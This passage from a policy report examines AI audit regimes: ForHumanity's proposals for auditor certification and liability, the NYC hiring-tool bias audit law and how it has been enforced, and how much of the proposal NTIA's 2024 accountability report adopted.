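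ForHumanity tried to fill this gap with criteria that it started drafting in 2020, before the law passed, and submitted to the City Council. Its *NYC Bias Audit* page still lists version 1.0 as "in progress". The scheme covers any system that searches for, screens or selects candidates, and lets a company with fewer than 25 employees replace each committee with one person. The city wrote its own rules and did not make ForHumanity's scheme compulsory.

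The page names a "Brown" among the contributors, almost certainly Carrier's co-author Shea Brown of BABL AI. Practising auditors know which criteria are workable, so their help is valuable. Brown's involvement also means that someone from an audit firm helped write rules that his firm's auditors would later study for their credential.

BABL AI's audits can end in "Pass", "Minor Remediations" or "Fail", whereas ForHumanity allows only two results. BABL AI also differs by giving guidance to prospective clients who aren't ready for an audit. Telling a client which documents are missing is harmless, but detailed advice on how to pass would conflict with ForHumanity's separation of advisers and auditors.

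BABL AI also lists reduced liability for auditors as an advantage of using set criteria, while ForHumanity wants such criteria partly to make liability enforceable. These aims are compatible because an auditor who makes only narrow statements is exposed to fewer legal claims.

The company runs the bias tests itself, and BABL AI's auditors check the documents, interview staff and inspect samples of the data. Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification and argue that it helps auditors stay impartial, because auditors who ran the tests would be judging their own work. They concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. BABL AI acknowledges that companies can still lie, hide problems or alter test results in ways its auditors can't detect, and certifying the auditors doesn't prevent this.

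Even an accurate audit can mislead if the city's method is flawed. When a vendor supplies data from several employers, the city's example appears to merge it all before calculating the ratios, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). Invented numbers for a tool that screens candidates for two jobs show why this matters:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
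|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 20 of 40 (50%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job B | 12 of 60 (20%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 32 of 100 (32%) | 31 of 100 (31%) | 0.97 |

Women do worse than men in both jobs, but the combined figures look almost equal because most of the women applied for the job that was easier to get. A certified auditor who followed the city's example would correctly report 0.97. Better training might lead the auditor to also report the figures for each job, but only changing the criteria would make every auditor do so.

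Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The 5% isn't a compliance rate, because an employer without a report may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by treating the score as one factor among several, a decision it makes before any auditor is involved.

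For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits published by employers that they knew of. By early November 2024, they had 44 reports covering 116 bias audits. That is a small number for a city with so many employers, though nobody knows how many audits the law required.

In the latest official review, from December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in the 32 published audits they reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline,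 and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible.

The 17 problems are not a failure rate for auditors because they are only potential violations, several could come from the same audit, and some may be the employer's fault, such as a badly posted summary. DLA Piper's account also doesn't separate certified auditors from others. None of these studies compared the two groups' work on similar tools, which would be necessary to find out whether ForHumanity's credential improves audits.

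They do show that an auditor's skill matters little if the employer can decide that it doesn't need an audit and the city rarely notices mistakes. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), WilmerHale told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, now that it has more money and staff. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

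## How much of the proposal did NTIA take up?

In its report of 27 March 2024, NTIA supported most of ForHumanity's general aims. It wanted independent audits, professional standards for auditors, and mandatory evaluations of some high-risk systems. But it did not adopt the proposal's central mechanism, in which auditors answer yes-or-no questions and are liable for false answers.

NTIA (2024) listed eight sets of recommendations in its fact sheet of the same day. Four relate to the proposal: guidelines for audits and auditors, clearer liability rules, required evaluations of high-risk systems, and a stronger central capacity in government to coordinate this work. The other four concern disclosure, funding, research and government contracts.

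### Where ForHumanity appears

Goodman refers to ForHumanity in seven of her 400 notes. Six cite its comment and one links to its website. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, appears in at least 18. But Goodman names ForHumanity in the main text when she discusses certifying auditors, whereas she usually calls a respondent "one commenter".

A citation shows only that somebody at NTIA read the comment and found it useful. NTIA agreed with some of the ideas it cited, and turned fewer of them into recommendations:

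| Subject (note) | In NTIA's discussion | In NTIA's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Broad audits that also cover cybersecurity, lifelong monitoring and human control (184) | One possible scope for an audit | Four broad areas to review, including risk and governance |
| Yes-or-no questions (235) | The view of "one commenter" | Nothing |
| Requirements for certified auditors (274) | NTIA agrees that auditor certification needs development | Guidelines, probably including auditor certifications |
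| ForHumanity's accessibility certificate (276) | An example of professional standards | Nothing |
| Sarbanes-Oxley independence, oversight and liability (281) | Reported alongside other commenters' doubts | Auditors disclose their independence criteria; liability stays open |
| Auditor certification programmes (285) | They "could help" | A way for regulators to recognise suitable certifications |
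| Lessons from drug regulation (364) | Worth considering, at least for high-risk systems | Further thought about certification before release |

Goodman cites no commenters at all in the recommendations chapter, so ForHumanity's absence from it means little.

### Certified and independent auditors

NTIA came closest to ForHumanity on certification. It recommended that federal agencies work with outside groups on basic guidelines for what an audit covers and how auditors should conduct it. It expected this work to produce auditor certifications and a way for regulators to recognise good ones. Even here, Goodman is tentative, writing that the need for expertise, independence and the protection of sensitive information "may militate towards a certification process".

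Official recognition could benefit ForHumanity, which trains auditors and already offers its criteria to governments, but it could benefit a competitor just as much. NTIA did not endorse any of ForHumanity's schemes. Goodman mentions the accessibility certificate as an example of how professional standards might strengthen audits, but she gives no evidence that certificate holders do better work.

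She considers it "relatively uncontroversial" that auditors should have to meet a prescribed professional standard of independence. Candidates include the Sarbanes-Oxley definition, which ForHumanity wanted, and the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which depends partly on what other services the auditor provided to the client in the previous 12 months, the same period ForHumanity uses in its manual. NTIA chose neither and instead asked auditors to disclose their criteria, with the aim of standardising them later. The public would then know if an auditor had advised its client in the past year, but auditors could still do so.

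NTIA was also less specific about oversight. One idea Goodman draws from the comments is to create boards like the PCAOB that would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. NTIA recommended no such boards, but wanted a central part of government to help coordinate audit standards and auditor certifications, and to keep a national registry of "disclosable" audits.

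ForHumanity's scheme requires a public report only where the law does. The registry would partly fix this weakness, to an extent that depends on how many audits count as disclosable. NTIA also wanted the government to be able to evaluate AI systems itself in case private auditors did poor work. Such evaluations could expose a careless auditor, much as PCAOB inspections do in finance, but NTIA proposed no penalty for the auditor.

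### Liability and yes-or-no questions

Goodman leaves open whether an auditor who gets an audit wrong should be liable only to the client who paid for it or also to the public. She calls auditors who are also liable to the public "public fiduciaries", meaning people with a legal duty to protect the public's interests. This is very close to ForHumanity's idea that an auditor works "over" a company and not for it. She considers the design of AI liability largely outside her scope and expects courts, agencies and legislatures to work it out.

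NTIA recommended bringing together legal experts, affected communities and others to discuss the subject. It added that independent evaluation might flourish only if the law exposed some people ("perhaps" auditors) to liability and protected others (perhaps researchers). ForHumanity could accept all of this, but its proposal had gone well beyond these tentative suggestions.

NTIA did see an advantage in yes-or-no audits. Goodman points out that an audit of a company's own claims is "more amenable to binary findings", and that consumer protection law already provides remedies for false commercial claims. Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical hiring software advertises a ratio of at least 0.80 between women's and men's selection rates, and an audit finds 0.75. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, could pursue the vendor for deception.

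In that case the penalty falls on the company that made the claim. ForHumanity also wanted a penalty for the auditor, which matters when the auditor wrongly confirms the 0.80. If an audit only checks claims, a vendor can also protect itself by claiming very little. NTIA anticipated this problem and recommended that audits apply substantive criteria whatever the company has claimed, and that a broad range of people help develop those criteria.

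NTIA departs furthest from ForHumanity on those criteria. Goodman's list of suggested audit questions uses "adequate" or "adequately" seven times and "sufficient" or "sufficiently" five times. One question is whether the system has reduced risks "to a sufficient degree", and it would be hard to prove in court that an answer to it was wrong.

NTIA's main safeguard against bad judgement is openness. Where auditors can't yet rely on agreed standards, it wanted them to publish their methods so that others could evaluate them. Goodman suggests that this may be the most important check on quality, with or without credentials. It is cheaper than litigation and suits questions with no simple answer. But it only works if someone competent reads the audit, and even then an auditor who gets a bad review may lose nothing as long as clients keep paying.

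The two approaches could still converge, because NTIA's list is a starting point, and somebody could turn each "adequate" into specific requirements. NTIA wanted auditors to follow consensus standards "where possible", but Goodman explains that this may not settle everything, because technical standards bodies are reluctant to resolve disputes about values. Yet a standard for bias audits may have to state how much difference between groups is acceptable, as the Center for Democracy & Technology told NTIA.

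Goodman concludes that separate laws or regulations must set such limits. This supports ForHumanity's practice of submitting its criteria to governments for approval, although she doesn't mention the practice.

She also complains about access to the standards. Buying those commenters cited would cost more than $1,700, and the public couldn't read at least one draft without joining the standards organisation or going through its national member. ForHumanity lets anyone comment on its drafts, so it already offers some of the participation that NTIA wanted from the established bodies.

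### Did the comment influence NTIA?

The overlap on certification is weak evidence that ForHumanity influenced NTIA. In April 2023, before anyone had commented, NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) raised the idea of certifying auditors and promised a report "focusing especially on the AI assurance ecosystem". Goodman also knew the subject well, having co-written a 2023 article on algorithmic auditing that coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak audits to mislead people about an AI system.

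Several other commenters wanted credentials for auditors. The American Institute of CPAs asked for professional licences. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted the government to help credential auditors, and thought this could lower costs and reduce the security risks of giving outsiders access to AI systems. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership wanted to require certification for anyone auditing high-risk applications.

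Goodman also had academic support. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied auditing in fields such as aviation and pharmaceuticals and strongly supported training and accrediting AI auditors. NTIA would probably have recommended some form of auditor certification even without ForHumanity's proposal.

ForHumanity's argument that liable auditors need yes-or-no questions is more distinctive, and Goodman attributes it to a single commenter. NTIA didn't recommend such questions. If it had, ForHumanity would have had a good claim to the credit. The comment may have had subtler effects, such as on how Goodman framed her question about public fiduciaries, but her citations can't establish that.

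### Objections to credentials

NTIA's main worry was that credentials could keep out good auditors. Goodman warns that if only a few bodies issue credentials, or if the requirements are too strict, they could create an artificial shortage of auditors and drive up prices.

Auditors were already scarce. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, told NTIA that only a few individuals and organisations had the expertise to audit the most advanced models. The AI company Anthropic reported that most people skilled at red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) worked in private AI labs. Strict independence rules would shrink the pool further. The Mozilla Foundation had made this point to the European Commission about audits under the Digital Services Act, noting that many likely audit firms had ties to the industry.

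A credential could also select for the wrong skills. Global Partners Digital wanted audit teams to include social scientists, human rights experts and members of affected communities. Some of these people might spot a harm that a specialist in audit criteria would miss, but not want to study for an exam. Requiring certification only for the person who leads the audit would avoid most of this problem.

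ForHumanity's credential is less likely to limit the supply of auditors than a professional licence would be, since in 2023 it required only online courses and exams. But Goodman recognises the general dilemma that lower standards might produce more auditors and worse audits.

NTIA recommended expanding the capacity for AI audits through federal support for training, test data, computing power and independent red-teaming. It also wanted the government to hire more experts of its own. This is sensible, but training takes years and Congress would have to provide much of the money.

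### Objections to compulsory audits

NTIA also recommended that agencies use existing or new powers to require independent evaluations of high-risk systems "as needed". This was probably its most contentious audit recommendation.

Many businesses thought it was too early to require outside audits. The HR Policy Association, which represents personnel executives at large employers, told NTIA that there were no mature, accepted standards for evaluating bias and fairness in AI systems. TechNet, a technology trade group, also called compulsory outside audits premature. New York City's experience lends some support to this objection, because the city's method can hide differences between men and women when an auditor combines data from several jobs.

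NTIA accepted that requiring audits of every high-risk system might not yet be feasible, and suggested delaying some requirements. But it argued that requirements would themselves help the field mature. The history of financial auditing supports this argument, since Congress made companies report their finances before FASB had set any standards.

The other common complaint was cost. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Certification Working Group replied, in effect, that this was modest compared with the cost of developing an AI system. Both could be right, because a bill that a large AI company would hardly notice might ruin a start-up. Goodman lists some ways to reduce the cost:

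- Developers of audit standards could share common parts instead of starting again for each industry.
- Auditors could ask specified questions about sensitive data without obtaining all of it.
- Audits could build on checks that companies already do internally.
- Government or industry associations could help companies to comply.

BSA, a software industry group, suggested the cheaper alternative of requiring companies to assess the impact of their own high-risk systems. Goodman agrees that internal assessments are useful and currently more mature than outside audits, but she points out that a company may judge itself leniently and often doesn't publish the result. With an internal assessment, there is also no independent auditor for ForHumanity's liability rule to apply to.

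Some critics of audits wanted more regulation. In a 2023 policy framework, the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC argued that rules relying mainly on audits tend to strengthen the biggest companies and overburden small ones. They were especially wary of audits by the company itself or by its contractors, and wanted companies to prove that their products were not harmful. ForHumanity's independence rules address the worry that auditors will favor the company, but they don't help a small company that can't afford an audit. NTIA responded that audits should not replace inspections by regulators.

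On the day of publication, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), made the opposite criticism, saying that NTIA's focus on regulation would not help the United States lead in adopting AI. According to ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar wanted businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers instead of "more auditors and lawyers". Omaar also considered voluntary frameworks more adaptable and more effective.

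NTIA had rejected a purely voluntary approach, while leaving plenty of room for voluntary measures. Money spent on auditors can't be spent on engineers, but audits could also help sales. An employer who can't tell whether a hiring tool works may hesitate to buy it, and a credible audit could help persuade them. Goodman makes a similar argument about certification, using the Energy Star label for efficient appliances as a model. She doesn't estimate whether the gain in trust would outweigh the cost, so the effect of compulsory audits on adoption remains uncertain.

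### What happened to the recommendations

NTIA had tied its recommendation on audit guidelines partly to work that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 assigned to NIST. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. NTIA's report had no legal force to revoke, but the order it was meant to build on was no longer in effect, and the administration that had commissioned it had left office.

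In July 2024 Senator John Hickenlooper introduced the VET AI Act, which was close to what NTIA had proposed four months earlier but would not have made audits compulsory. The bill would have required NIST to write voluntary guidelines for people who evaluate AI systems, and created a committee to recommend criteria for certifying those evaluators. Congress did not pass it before its term ended in January 2025.

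International standards bodies made more progress. In July 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42006, which was still a draft when Goodman wrote. It sets requirements for the organisations that audit and certify a company's AI management system, meaning the policies and processes the company uses to govern its AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets the requirements for the company itself. This division resembles the one in finance between auditing standards and accounting standards.

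These standards cover only part of what ForHumanity wanted. A company could manage its AI in an orderly way, earn a certificate, and still use hiring software with a ratio of 0.75. ISO also can't make an auditor liable to the public.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require by law annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models (Morrison Foerster, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026). The audits start in 2028, which gives companies and auditors time to prepare, much as NTIA had suggested for such requirements.

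The resemblance doesn't show that Illinois legislators were following NTIA, let alone ForHumanity. The law also has a different target from most of ForHumanity's schemes. It covers frontier developers, so an employer that only uses AI to screen job applicants wouldn't need an audit. The companies that do need one will be looking for auditors in the part of the field where GovAI found few.
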